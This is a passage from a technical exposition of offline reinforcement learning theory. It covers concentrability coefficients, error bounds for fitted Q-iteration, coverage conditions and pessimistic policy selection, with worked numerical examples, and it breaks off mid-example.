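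$$f(s_0,\pi)-V^\pi(s_0)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[f(s,a)-(\mathcal{B}^\pi f)(s,a)\big].$$

The occupancy $d^\pi(s,a)$ is $(1-\gamma)$ times the expected discounted number of visits to $(s,a)$, so it sums to 1 over all pairs. The error in the estimated return is therefore the average Bellman error, weighted by $d^\pi$, times the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$.

We can apply the lemma to the lucky dataset from the grid. Let $f$ be the plug-in method's $\widehat Q^*$, and let $\pi$ be the policy that goes right. The only Bellman error on its path is at the middle exit, where $f$ is 3.321 and its true Bellman image is 3.072, a difference of 0.249. The policy keeps pushing at that exit, so this state-action pair has an occupancy of 0.630. The lemma gives $0.630\times0.249/0.1\approx1.570$, which equals the method's overestimate of the value of going right.

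The regression controls the Bellman error under $\mu$, but the lemma needs it under $d^\pi$. To pass from one to the other, define the concentrability coefficient of $\pi$ as

$$C_\pi=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

No pair counts more than $C_\pi$ times as heavily under $d^\pi$ as under $\mu$, so the mean squared error grows by at most that factor. An average is also never larger than the root mean square. Together these give

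$$\big|f(s_0,\pi)-V^\pi(s_0)\big|\le\frac{\sqrt{C_\pi}}{1-\gamma}\,\lVert f-\mathcal{B}^\pi f\rVert_\mu.$$

On the grid with uniform data, $C_\pi$ for going right is $0.630\times44\approx27.7$. The root-mean-square Bellman error in the lucky dataset is 0.050, so the inequality bounds the error by 2.66. The actual error is 1.57.

### The guarantee for choosing a policy

Now let the learner estimate the value of every policy in a class $\Pi$ this way and return the policy with the highest estimate. As with the plug-in method, its loss is at most the sum of two evaluation errors, one for the best policy in the class, $\pi_\Pi$, and one for the learned policy. Jiang and Xie obtain, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

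$$V^{\pi_\Pi}(s_0)-V^{\pi_D}(s_0)\lesssim\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{F}||\Pi|/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $C$ is the largest $C_\pi$ in $\Pi$ and $\mathcal{F}$ is complete for every policy in $\Pi$.

$V_{\max}$ is the range of the regression targets, so it sets the scale of their noise. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from the telescoping lemma, which sums Bellman errors along the path. With rewards between 0 and 1, the product of the two factors is $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, so raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by 100 and the required data by 10,000.

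$C$ multiplies the required data directly. It has to be the maximum over $\Pi$ because we don't know in advance which policy the learner will return. (The next section takes up how large $C$ can be.)

The logarithm measures capacity, that is, how many functions and policies the learner has to tell apart using the data. Squaring the number of functions only doubles its logarithm, so $\mathcal{F}$ can be very large. Chen and Jiang use this to show that a learner with a list of candidate MDPs needs only the true one to be on the list. The learner uses the optimal value functions of all the candidates as $\mathcal{F}$ and their Bellman images under all the candidates as the helper class. The helper class then contains every image the learner needs, and the logarithm of its size is at most twice the logarithm of the list's size. The result concerns how much data the learner needs and does not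 account for the computing time to search the list.

The number of states does not appear in the guarantee, which is its main advantage over the earlier bounds for countable states. But the guarantee is wasteful in small problems. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains every function on the $SA$ state-action pairs, with values rounded to $m$ levels, then $\log|\mathcal{F}|=SA\log m$. With uniform data, $C$ can also be close to $SA$, so the required data grows like $(SA)^2$, while the plug-in method needs data proportional only to $SA$. The guarantee is useful when good coverage and a small class keep both $C$ and $\log|\mathcal{F}|$ far below the number of states.

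### Acting greedily on a fitted function

Fitted Q-iteration does not search through policies. It fits an approximation to $Q^*$ and acts greedily on it. The tool for this case is the generalized performance-difference lemma, which holds for any two policies $\pi'$ and $\pi$ and any function $f$:

$$V^{\pi'}(s_0)-V^{\pi}(s_0)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'}}\big[f(s,\pi')-f(s,\pi)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi'}}\big[\mathcal{B}^\pi f-f\big]+\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}\big[f-\mathcal{B}^\pi f\big]\Big).$$

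Let $\pi'$ be the optimal policy and $\pi$ the greedy policy of $f$. The first expectation is then never positive, because the greedy policy takes the action with the highest $f$ in every state. Dropping it leaves only Bellman errors under the occupancies of the optimal and learned policies. In the lucky dataset, the three contributions are −1.196, 0 and 1.570, the same as in the plug-in method's three-part split.

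The data therefore need to cover both policies. If $C$ is a bound for both, the loss is at most $2\sqrt{C}\,\lVert f-\mathcal{B}f\rVert_\mu/(1-\gamma)$. Duan and colleagues prove the equivalent bound for tasks with a fixed number of steps, and compare the Bellman error to the surrogate losses used in classification. The return is hard to optimise directly because it jumps whenever a greedy action changes, whereas the Bellman error varies smoothly with $f$.

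### The three parts of the fitted Q-iteration bound

In fitted Q-iteration, $\widehat Q_k$ approximates the Bellman image of the previous function, $\mathcal{B}\widehat Q_{k-1}$, rather than its own. Let $e$ be the largest value of $\lVert\widehat Q_k-\mathcal{B}\widehat Q_{k-1}\rVert_\mu$ over the $K$ iterations. Chen and Jiang track the distance to $Q^*$ under any distribution of state-action pairs that some policy can produce at some step. Each iteration shrinks the distance it inherits by a factor of $\gamma$ and adds at most $\sqrt{C}\,e$, so after $K$ iterations it is at most

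$$\frac{\sqrt{C}\,e}{1-\gamma}+\gamma^KV_{\max}.$$

Acting greedily on $\widehat Q_K$ at every step can lose up to $2/(1-\gamma)$ times as much return. In this argument, $C$ must cover the distribution at each step, a stronger requirement than covering the discounted average. On the grid with uniform data, $C$ is 44 because a policy can be at a particular state-action pair with certainty after one move.

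The error $e$ itself has two sources. The class may contain no good approximation to the Bellman image, and the regression may miss the best available one because the sample is finite. The inherent Bellman error limits the first of these:

$$\varepsilon_{\mathcal{F}}=\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\ \inf_{g\in\mathcal{F}}\ \lVert g-\mathcal{B}f\rVert_\mu.$$

The inherent Bellman error is zero if the class is complete, but it can be large even when $\mathcal{F}$ contains $Q^*$. In the two-state example of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, with equal shares of data from the two states, the Bellman image of the function with weight $w$ is at distance $0.57|w|$ from the class. The inherent Bellman error is therefore infinite if $w$ can be any number.

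Putting the pieces together, with $\pi_K$ for the greedy policy of $\widehat Q_K$, gives

$$V^*(s_0)-V^{\pi_K}(s_0)\lesssim\underbrace{\frac{\gamma^KV_{\max}}{1-\gamma}}_{\text{unfinished iterations}}+\underbrace{\frac{\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon_{\mathcal{F}}}{(1-\gamma)^2}}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{\frac{V_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{N}}}_{\text{estimation}}.$$

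This is Chen and Jiang's bound for independent tuples, without its constants. They define the inherent Bellman error as a squared distance, so it appears under a root in their version. Their full bound also has a cross term in $N^{-1/4}$, but it is a geometric mean of the approximation and estimation parts, so it never exceeds the larger of them. The bound holds after any number of iterations, even if the fitted functions oscillate.

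The first part shrinks quickly with more iterations. With the proof's constant of 2, it falls below a tenth of $V_{\max}$ after 51 iterations at $\gamma=0.9$ and 757 at $\gamma=0.99$.

Munos and Szepesvári had already proved a bound with these three parts and the same $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ factor on the approximation error. Their algorithm fits state values and needs a simulator. Its target for a state is the largest of several sample averages, one for each action, and the largest average tends to be too high even when every average is unbiased. The simulator has to draw many next states per action to limit this bias, which slows the overall rate to $N^{-1/6}$. They expected fitting action values to remove the problem, as it does in fitted Q-iteration, where each target is for one recorded action.

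The exponents also depend on the proof. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) gives a bound for fitted Q-iteration with $1/(1-\gamma)^3$ in front and $\gamma^{K/2}$ in place of $\gamma^K$. At $\gamma=0.99$, the extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 100, and the slower decay doubles the number of iterations needed for the same reduction. Both proofs are valid for the same algorithm, so neither exponent is necessarily the true one.

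### How the parts relate to the two terms

If we fix $K$ and let $N$ grow, the estimation part vanishes, so the other two parts bound the asymptotic bias if a limit policy exists. The estimation part is guaranteed to bound the finite-data error only when the other two parts are zero, because the bound limits only the total gap. If the bias is smaller than its own bound, the finite-data error can exceed the estimation part by up to the difference.

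The drug example from the previous section shows how. The drug gains 3 points for infected patients and loses 1 for everyone else, and the functions in the class don't depend on infection status. Suppose 26% of the recorded drug treatments went to infected patients. With unlimited data, the estimated value of the drug is $0.26\times3-0.74\times1=0.04$, so the learner treats everyone and gains 0.6 points per patient, as before.

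With 1,600 recorded treatments, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.044 and is negative in about 17% of datasets. In those datasets the learner treats nobody and gains nothing. The finite-data error is therefore about 0.10, more than twice the typical sampling error in the estimate. If the class could represent the true values, a wrong choice would lower the return by no more than the errors in the estimates. Here the misfit makes the two estimates close even though the policies' returns differ by 0.6, so a small sampling error can cause a large loss.

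The bounds can also be far too high. In the two-state example with the option to quit, the learner converges to the true values when a fifth of the non-quitting data comes from state 1, so its asymptotic bias is zero. The inherent Bellman error is still infinite, because it is a worst case over all functions in the class, including those the iterations never reach. $C$ is likewise a worst case over policies. The greedy bound allows a loss of 4.7, even with the exact Bellman errors from the lucky dataset and separate coefficients for the optimal and learned policies. The actual loss is 0.375, and no policy starting from the centre can lose more than 1.793.

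We therefore can't tell which of the two terms is larger by comparing the parts of the bound, because the approximation part can be large even when the bias is zero.

### Choosing the size of the class

The parts are more useful for working out how the class should grow with the dataset. Let $D$ be the number of adjustable weights. If a computer stores each weight in 32 bits, the class has at most $2^{32D}$ functions, so $\log|\mathcal{F}|$ is at most about $22D$ and the estimation part grows like $\sqrt{D/N}$. Suppose the approximation part falls like $D^{-\alpha}$ for some $\alpha>0$.

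That assumption needs justification, because adding functions to a class can move it further from completeness. Munos and Szepesvári justify it for tasks in which nearby states have similar rewards and similar distributions of next states. In these tasks, the Bellman image of any bounded function is smooth, even if the function is not, so all the images lie in one fixed set of smooth functions. If a sequence of classes approximates this whole set better and better, its inherent Bellman error goes to zero.

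Leaving out constants, the error to minimise is

$$D^{-\alpha}+\sqrt{D/N}.$$

If $D$ is too small the first term dominates, and if it is too large the second does. Setting them equal gives

$$D=N^{1/(1+2\alpha)},\qquad\text{error}\approx N^{-\alpha/(1+2\alpha)}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero instead changes $D$ only by a constant factor. The factors $C$ and $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ multiply both parts, so they raise the error without changing how $D$ should grow.

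For $\alpha=1$, the error falls like $N^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as much data and twice as many weights. The table shows the sum of the two terms for two fixed classes and for the best class at each sample size.

| Tuples | Error with 10 weights | Error with 40 weights | Best number of weights | Error with the best number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.200 | 0.225 | 16 | 0.189 |
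| 8,000 | 0.135 | 0.096 | 32 | 0.094 |
| 64,000 | 0.113 | 0.050 | 63 | 0.047 |
| Unlimited | 0.100 | 0.025 | No limit | 0 |

The small class is better at 1,000 tuples and worse from 8,000 onwards. The errors vary little near the best size, so a moderately wrong choice adds little error.

$\alpha$ depends on the number of state variables $d$ and on the smoothness $s$ of the target function, which is roughly the number of derivatives it has. *Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Structured Cyclic MDPs* (Lee, Cristello Sarteau and Kosorok, 2026) lists $\alpha=s/d$ for radial basis functions and transformers and $\alpha=2s/d$ for deep networks with rectified linear units. With two derivatives and two variables, $s/d$ is 1, as in the table. With two derivatives and 20 variables, it is 0.1, and halving the error takes $2^{12}=4{,}096$ times as much data. For those deep networks, $\alpha$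 would be 0.2 and the factor $2^7=128$.

### Diabetes care and actions that are curves

Lee and colleagues apply this calculation to tasks that repeat a cycle of stages. Their main example is type 1 diabetes, where morning, later and overnight decisions use different information. They fit a separate function for each stage and link the stages through the regression targets. Their bound again has one part that shrinks geometrically with each iteration and one that combines approximation and estimation error.

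Separate functions help by raising $\alpha$. Suppose a cycle has four stages with three variables each, none of them shared. A single function for the whole cycle takes 12 inputs, while each separate function takes three. If the class has $\alpha=3/d$, the error falls like $N^{-1/6}$ for the single function and like $N^{-1/3}$ for the separate ones. Halving the error then takes 64 times as much data with the single function, but only eight times as much with separate ones.

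However, the theorem measures approximation error only by the distance from the class to $Q^*$ and does not require completeness. The two-state example with the option to quit is a counterexample, once we add a constant to its rewards to make them nonnegative and cap the weight to keep the values bounded. The class still contains $Q^*$ and the data cover every pair, so the stated bound goes to zero with more data and iterations. Yet with equal shares of data from the two states, the learner quits and loses everything it could have gained. The theorem therefore needs a further condition. The class-size calculation still holds if $D^{-\alpha}$ instead bounds the inherent Bellman error, and smooth transitions would be enough for that.

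Lin and colleagues use the same form for actions that are whole curves. Their analysis extends *Fitted Q-iteration in continuous action-space MDPs* (Antos, Szepesvári and Munos, 2007), which replaced the greedy choice in each state with a search for the policy that has the highest average estimated value. The part of the bound for unfinished iterations becomes $(\gamma C_B)^K$, where $C_B$ limits how much a single transition can enlarge an error measured on the logged states. The main theorem requires $\gamma C_B<1$, so at $\gamma=0.95$ each step can enlarge the error by at most about 5%.

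The resulting rates are slow. For a neural network that summarises each curve by one learned number, the excess loss falls as $N^{-1/6}$ under favourable conditions with finitely many states. The extension to continuous states gives $N^{-1/14}$, so halving the excess loss would take 16,384 times as much data.

Lin and colleagues also trained policies for a simulated pendulum on 20 datasets at each of five sizes. As the datasets grew from 2,000 to 32,000 transitions, the average normalized value rose from 0.587 to 0.702 for policies that choose a torque curve, but only from 0.531 to 0.560 for policies restricted to a constant torque in each interval. This is consistent with the restriction lowering value more than the shortage of data does, though the experiment does not measure the limit of either method.

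### Do capacity bounds apply to neural networks?

Modern networks have so many weights that these bounds can be too loose to be informative. A network with a million 32-bit weights has $\log|\mathcal{F}|$ of up to about 22 million. At $\gamma=0.99$, even with $C=1$ and a constant of 1, the guarantee for choosing a policy needs more than 220 billion tuples to fall below the trivial value $V_{\max}$. The bound for fitted Q-iteration has one more factor of the horizon and would need 10,000 times as many.

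A more refined measure of capacity does not automatically help. Duan and colleagues replace the count of functions with Rademacher complexity. For inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and independent random signs $\sigma_i=\pm1$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma_if(x_i)\Big],$$

which measures how well the class can fit pure noise. If a network with outputs between −1 and 1 is large enough to reproduce every pattern of signs on the dataset, this quantity is 1, its largest possible value. The bound is then useless, whether or not the trained network predicts well on new data.

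Duan and colleagues acknowledge that most results in the field cover only restricted classes and rest on strong assumptions that rarely hold in practice. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, observes that reinforcement learning theory often lags behind empirical success by years.

The capacity of a function class need not depend on its number of weights. For linear functions of given features, Munos and Szepesvári cite a bound that depends on the size of the weights and features but not on the number of features, which can be infinite. Duan and colleagues also use a local version of Rademacher complexity, which counts only functions whose error is already small. These measures can be small even for a class with a huge number of weights. Applying them to a particular network still requires showing that training keeps the network inside such a class. The rates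 listed by Lee and colleagues avoid that question by assuming a network whose size grows with the data at a prescribed speed.

A stronger reply is that the capacity of the function class affects the bound only through the regression step. The telescoping lemma, the change of distribution and the recursion over iterations hold for any fitted function, including a very large network. We can leave the regression error $e$ in the bound and ask separately why it is small for such a network. The bound still describes how a given regression error turns into lost return, and which tasks and datasets make that loss larger.

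This makes the bound applicable to networks, but not tight. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, $C=25$, and every regression has a root-mean-square error of 0.01, a thousandth of the range of values. The regression errors then contribute $2\sqrt{25}\times0.01/0.1^2=10$ to the bound, which is already the largest loss any policy can have.

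## How well must the data cover states and actions?

In a finite MDP, if the data distribution $\mu$ has full support ($\mu(s,a) > 0$ for every state-action pair), the task can be identified in the limit of infinite data. Full support also ensures that $C$, the largest ratio of a policy's occupancy to $\mu$, is finite. But it doesn't guarantee a useful convergence rate, because $\mu(s,a)$ can be arbitrarily small.

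If a pair has $\mu(s,a)=10^{-9}$, at least 99.9% of datasets with a million tuples do not contain the pair. From those datasets, a learner finds out no more about it than if $\mu(s,a)$ were zero.

### How large the coefficients get

With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the $SA$ probabilities $\mu(s,a)$ sum to 1, so the smallest is at most $1/(SA)$. Any guarantee that depends on the smallest probability, such as the earlier one for the plug-in method, therefore needs at least on the order of $SA$ tuples.

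Jiang and Xie point out that $C$ does not have to grow with the number of states. Suppose a shop has a million types of customer, who arrive in the same proportions whatever the shop does, and its records come from making each customer one of four offers, chosen uniformly at random. The rarest customer-offer pair has a probability of at most one in four million, but $C$ is only 4, because no policy can make any pair more than four times as frequent as it is in the records.

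In other tasks $C$ is enormous whatever the data distribution, because different policies visit mostly different state-action pairs. One example is a tree in which each of $A$ actions leads to a new state, for $H$ steps. The last step has $A^H$ state-action pairs, so at least one of them has $\mu(s,a)\le A^{-H}$. Some policy reaches that pair with certainty, so if $C$ must cover each step separately, it is at least $A^H$. With two actions and 20 steps, this is more than a million. If $C$ uses discounted occupancy instead, the last step has less weight, but $C$ is still at least 14,000 at $\gamma=0.9$.

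Jiang and Xie contrast the tree with low-rank MDPs, where $T(s,a,s')$ is the inner product of a vector of $d$ numbers for $(s,a)$ and another for $s'$. The state distributions of all policies then lie in a space of at most $d$ dimensions. Some set of $d$ policies has state distributions that can be combined, with weights between −1 and 1, to give any other policy's distribution. An equal mixture of these $d$ distributions therefore covers every policy's states with a ratio of at most $d$, and choosing actions uniformly at random raises this bound to $Ad$. With $d=10$ and four actions, some data distribution achieves $C\le40$ for any number of states, though a hospital's or a shop's records may not resemble that distribution.

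### Coverage measured by features

A ratio of probabilities ignores what the learner can infer from one state-action pair about another. The bounds use $C_\pi$ only to get from the mean squared Bellman error on the data to the average Bellman error along the policy's path. We can therefore replace it by the ratio that actually matters for the function class:

$$C^{\mathrm{avg}}_\pi=\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[f-\mathcal{B}^\pi f]\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(f-\mathcal{B}^\pi f)^2\big]}.$$

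If $\mathcal{F}$ is complete and consists of linear functions of a feature vector $\phi(s,a)$, then

$$C^{\mathrm{avg}}_\pi\le \bar\phi_\pi^{\top}\,\Sigma_\mu^{-1}\,\bar\phi_\pi,$$

where $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the policy's average feature vector and $\Sigma_\mu$ is the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the data.

For example, suppose each patient receives one dose of a drug, and the expected outcome is a straight-line function of the dose, so the features are 1 and the dose. Half of the recorded patients received 0 mg and half received 2 mg. A policy that gives everyone 1 mg has an infinite density ratio, because no recorded patient received that dose. But its feature coefficient is 1, the same as if every recorded patient had received 1 mg. For a policy that gives everyone 4 mg, the coefficient is 10, so the learner needs ten times as much data for the same accuracy.

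Errors can also cancel along a policy's path. If a policy gives half the patients 0 mg and the other half 4 mg, its coefficient is 2. A stricter version of the coefficient, which compares the mean squared error under the policy with that under the data, is 5.2.

All these figures depend on the assumption that the outcome follows a straight line. If the outcome dipped sharply at 1 mg, we could not detect it from these records, however many we had.

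### Bounded coverage and a correct class

The bounds so far assume both good coverage and Bellman completeness. Chen and Jiang (2019) conjectured that good coverage is not enough if the class is only known to contain the true value function. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved this conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In their examples, $C$ is at most 16 and the class has only two functions, one of which is the value function of every policy, but any learner still needs a number of tuples that grows at least as fast as $S^{1/3}$.

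In their task, the agent's only real decision is its first action. Action 1 leads to a steady reward. Action 2 leads to one of many middle states, chosen at random from a subset that the learner does not know. From there the agent moves either to a good end state, with a reward of 1 at every step, or to a bad one with no reward. The middle states outside the subset are decoys that no policy can reach. They lead either to the bad end state or to a hidden end state, whose reward makes a decoy exactly as valuable as a reachable middle state.

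The task comes in two versions:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of middle states that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of the good end from a reachable state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of the hidden end from a decoy | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Share of middle-state tuples ending in the good end | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Share ending in the hidden end | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Value of action 1 at $\gamma=0.9$ | 3.04 | 3.04 |
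| Value of action 2 at $\gamma=0.9$ | 2.03 | 4.05 |

The data distribution covers all middle states equally, including decoys, but contains no tuples that start in the hidden end state. The recorded rewards and the overall frequencies of the end states are therefore the same in both versions. To tell the versions apart, the learner has to work out which middle states are reachable, which requires seeing the same state more than once. This rarely happens when there are few tuples and many states.

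Foster and colleagues' proof shows that with up to about $S^{1/3}/20$ tuples, every learner has an average loss of at least $\gamma^2/(32(1-\gamma))$ on some task in the family, or about 0.25 at $\gamma=0.9$. With a trillion states, this covers only datasets of up to 500 tuples. The true threshold is probably higher, since repeated states become common only at around $\sqrt S$ tuples, or a million in this example.

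The decoys cause the difficulty. If the data contained only reachable middle states, the frequency of the good end state would give the answer almost immediately. Foster and colleagues call the presence of decoys in the data over-coverage. The extra tuples are correct, but the learner cannot tell which ones to discard. An online agent could find the answer by trying action 2 a number of times that does not depend on $S$.

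The example violates full support because $\mu$ is zero in the hidden end state. Restoring full support with a probability of $10^{-9}$ would change almost no dataset of ordinary size. The violation also doesn't prevent identification. Since $C$ is finite for every policy, every reachable pair has positive probability, and the plug-in method finds the best action with unlimited data, so the loss is entirely finite-data error.

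Bellman completeness would also fail here. Applying version 2's Bellman operator to version 1's value function gives reachable states three times the value of decoys. A complete class would need one such function for every possible set of reachable states, so the logarithm of the class's size would grow in proportion to $S$.

The problem remains even when real policies collect the tuples, which rules out unreachable states. Foster and colleagues replace the hidden end state with further layers of middle states that every policy reaches only with a tiny probability. The required number of tuples then grows either like a power of $S$ or exponentially in $C$ or the effective horizon.

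They cite a 2021 algorithm by Xie and Jiang that needs only realizability if coverage is stronger, with $T(s,a,s')/\mu(s')$ bounded for every transition, including transitions from unreachable states. They also note that under realizability and a weaker coverage condition, on features alone, there are MDPs with just two states in which no learner can find the best policy, even from infinitely many tuples.

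### Rare actions and lucky averages

The requirement to cover every policy comes partly from the task and partly from the algorithm. An algorithm that picks the policy with the highest estimated return needs accurate estimates even for poor policies.

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) illustrates this with a bandit (a task with one state) that has 1,000 actions. Each action gives a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The first action succeeds 99% of the time and the others 1% of the time. The dataset has 10,000 trials of the first action and one trial of each of the others.

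The observed average for the first action is almost certainly below 1. About ten of the other actions will have succeeded in their only trial, so their average is exactly 1. The chance that none of the other actions succeeded is $0.99^{999}$, or about 0.00004. A learner that picks the action with the highest average therefore almost always loses 0.98, even though over 90% of its data come from the best action.

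This loss is also finite-data error. With ten times as many independent tuples in the same proportions, each rare action would have about ten trials, and the learner would be misled in only about 0.5% of datasets. For any fixed bandit with full support, the error vanishes as the dataset grows. But Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for every dataset size of at least 500, there is a bandit on which this learner loses nearly 0.3 on average, even though the best action makes up more than 90% of the data.

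### Choosing by the lower bound

The remedy is pessimism: rank the actions by a lower bound on their reward. Let $\hat r(a)$ be the average reward in the $N(a)$ trials of action $a$. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every average is within

$$b(a)=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2A/\delta)}{2N(a)}}$$

of the true mean $r(a)$. The learner picks the action $\hat a$ with the highest lower bound $L(a)=\hat r(a)-b(a)$.

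In the bandit with 1,000 actions and $\delta=0.05$, $b(a)$ is 0.023 for the first action and 2.30 for each of the others. The lower bound is about 0.967 for the first action and −1.30 for a lucky action, so the learner picks the first action.

The general argument takes one line. If all the lower bounds are valid, then $r(\hat a)\ge L(\hat a)\ge L(a^*)$, where $a^*$ is the best action. Hence

$$r(a^*)-r(\hat a)\le r(a^*)-L(a^*)\le 2b(a^*).$$

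The loss here is at most 0.046, because the bound depends only on the uncertainty about the best action. The other 999 actions affect the bound only through the logarithm. The same argument works with any action in place of $a^*$, so if the data contain few trials of the best action but many of a good one, the learner does nearly as well as the good action.

Buckman and colleagues put this in a form that covers policies in general. Let $\widehat V^\pi$ be the estimated value of policy $\pi$. The loss of a learner that maximises $\widehat V^\pi$ is at most

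$$\min_{\pi}\Big\{\underbrace{V^*-V^{\pi}}_{\text{loss of }\pi}+\underbrace{V^\pi-\widehat V^\pi}_{\text{underestimate}}\Big\}+\max_{\pi}\underbrace{\big(\widehat V^\pi-V^\pi\big)}_{\text{overestimate}}.$$

The first part is small if there is one good policy whose value the learner does not underestimate by much. The second is small only if the learner overestimates no policy. If $\widehat V^\pi$ is a lower bound for every policy, the second part is at most zero and we can drop it. The penalty has to vary between policies, though, because subtracting the same constant from every estimate would not change which policy the learner chooses.

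### Pessimism with many states

In a bandit, the learner can count the trials of each action, but in an MDP the uncertainty about a policy depends on which states the policy visits, and this depends on the unknown transitions. The learner therefore can't compute $C_\pi$ and use it to set the penalty.

Jiang and Xie describe a way round this, due to Xie and others in 2021. For each policy $\pi$ in a class $\Pi$, the learner keeps every function in $\mathcal{F}$ that is consistent with the data:

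$$\mathcal{F}_\pi=\big\{f\in\mathcal{F}:\ \text{the estimate of }\lVert f-\mathcal{B}^\pi f\rVert_\mu^2\text{ is at most }\varepsilon_0\big\}.$$

The estimate is the corrected Bellman residual from the earlier sections, and $\varepsilon_0$ is proportional to $V_{\max}^2\log(|\mathcal{F}||\Pi|/\delta)/N$. This threshold is large enough to keep the true value function $Q^\pi$ in the set with high probability. The smallest value of $f(s_0,\pi)$ over all $f$ in the set is then a lower bound on $V^\pi(s_0)$, and the learner returns the policy with the highest lower bound.

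The set adapts to coverage without anyone having to calculate $C_\pi$. If a policy stays where data are plentiful, all functions in its set have small Bellman errors along its path, so they nearly agree on its value. If it goes elsewhere, the set includes functions that assign very low values there. Suppose the grid data contain unlimited tuples for every pair except the attempts to leave on the right. A function can assign those attempts a value of zero without conflicting with any tuple, so the lower bound for going right is zero. The lower bound for going left is its true value, 1.793.

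For any comparison policy $\pi_c$ in $\Pi$, the guarantee is

$$V^{\pi_c}(s_0)-V^{\pi_D}(s_0)\lesssim\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi_c}\log(|\mathcal{F}||\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}.$$

This is the earlier guarantee for choosing a policy, except that the coefficient of the comparison policy $\pi_c$ replaces the largest coefficient in the class. Requiring the data to cover only the comparison policy is called single-policy coverage. The requirements on $\mathcal{F}$ are also weaker. It has to be complete only for the Bellman operator of $\pi_c$. For every other policy $\pi$, it only has to contain $Q^\pi$, because the lower bounds for those policies have to be valid but not tight.

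Searching over all policies and functions is usually impractical. Jiang and Xie also describe a version that alternates between finding the most pessimistic consistent function for the current policy and shifting the policy towards actions to which that function assigns high values.

With neural networks, nobody has a reliable way to compute the uncertainty. Buckman and colleagues note that most deep-learning methods are instead "proximal", meaning that they penalise policies for departing from the one that collected the data. This penalty does not shrink as the dataset grows, so it can leave an asymptotic bias even when the data determine the task completely. If the penalty is weighted heavily enough, the method copies the recorded behaviour.

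In their simulated 8 × 8 grid, the plug-in method and the method with an uncertainty penalty both approached the best return as the dataset grew to 200,000 transitions, while the proximal method did not. They also tested the proximal method with neural networks on four small video games, using 500,000 transitions each. An ordinary learner did well with random data but badly with data from a near-optimal player, while the proximal learner generally did well with both. In Freeway, the proximal learner did little better than copying the behavior in the data, even with mixed data from which the ordinary learner learned a nearly optimal policy.

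### Between $1/N$ and $1/\sqrt N$

Data from an expert can be more useful than data that cover all states and actions. Rashidinejad and colleagues measure how far a dataset is from expert data by $C_{\pi^*}$, the coefficient of an optimal policy. It equals 1 only if $\mu$ is exactly that policy's occupancy, and it grows as more of the data come from elsewhere.

Consider tasks with $S$ states in which actions do not affect later states. Up to logarithmic factors, the expected loss of their pessimistic learner is at most of order

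$$\sqrt{\frac{S\,(C_{\pi^*}-1)}{N}}+\frac{S}{N},$$

and no method can do better in the worst case. The learner does not need to know $C_{\pi^*}$.

The $S/N$ term comes from states that are missing from the data. If all the data come from an expert, the recorded action in each state is optimal, so the learner can lose reward only in states it has never seen. A state with probability $p$ is missing from the dataset with probability about $e^{-pN}$, so with rewards between 0 and 1 it adds at most about $pe^{-pN}$ to the expected loss. This is at most $1/(eN)$ for any $p$, so the total over all $S$ states is at most about $S/(eN)$. The other term appears when the data also contain worse actions, because the learner must then compare noisy averages.

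With 100 states and 10,000 tuples, the formula gives 0.01 for expert data ($C_{\pi^*}=1$) and 0.11 for data with $C_{\pi^*}=2$. Reducing 0.11 to about 0.01 takes roughly a hundred times as much data. The fast rate at $C_{\pi^*}=1$ also requires full support to fail, because expert data contain only the expert's actions.

For general MDPs they prove the same two rates, with additional powers of the horizon. The loss is of order $S/((1-\gamma)^4N)$ if $C_{\pi^*}$ is below $1+1/N$, and $\sqrt{SC_{\pi^*}/((1-\gamma)^5N)}$ otherwise. For coefficients clearly above 1, this matches their lower bound except that it requires $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ times as much data, a factor of 100 at $\gamma=0.9$. For coefficients only slightly above 1, they had only a conjecture about whether the bound should contain $C_{\pi^*}$ or $C_{\pi^*}-1$.

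Pessimism is not always the best choice. In a bandit whose best action makes up 80% of the data, picking the most frequent action has an expected loss of at most about $2\times10^{-10}$ with 100 tuples. The pessimistic learner has no comparable guarantee. But this rule of picking the most frequent action can fail completely if the best action makes up less than half of the data. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no setting of $\delta$ makes their pessimistic bandit learner optimal in both cases.

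### When good value estimates do not settle the decision

The guarantee for single-policy coverage assumes that $\mathcal{F}$ contains the value function of every policy under consideration, but fitted Q-iteration and many practical methods are designed to estimate only $Q^*$. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) proved in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that single-policy coverage is not enough even if $\mathcal{F}$ contains $Q^*$ and is Bellman complete.

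Their proof uses four kinds of MDP. At the start, the agent chooses between actions $u$ and $v$. One of them gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 and leads to a random state in group A. The other gives a reward of 1 with probability $1/2+\Delta$ and leads to a random state in group B. Every state in group A leads to a final state $s_A$, and every state in group B leads to $s_B$. The agent then takes one of three actions, and the task ends:

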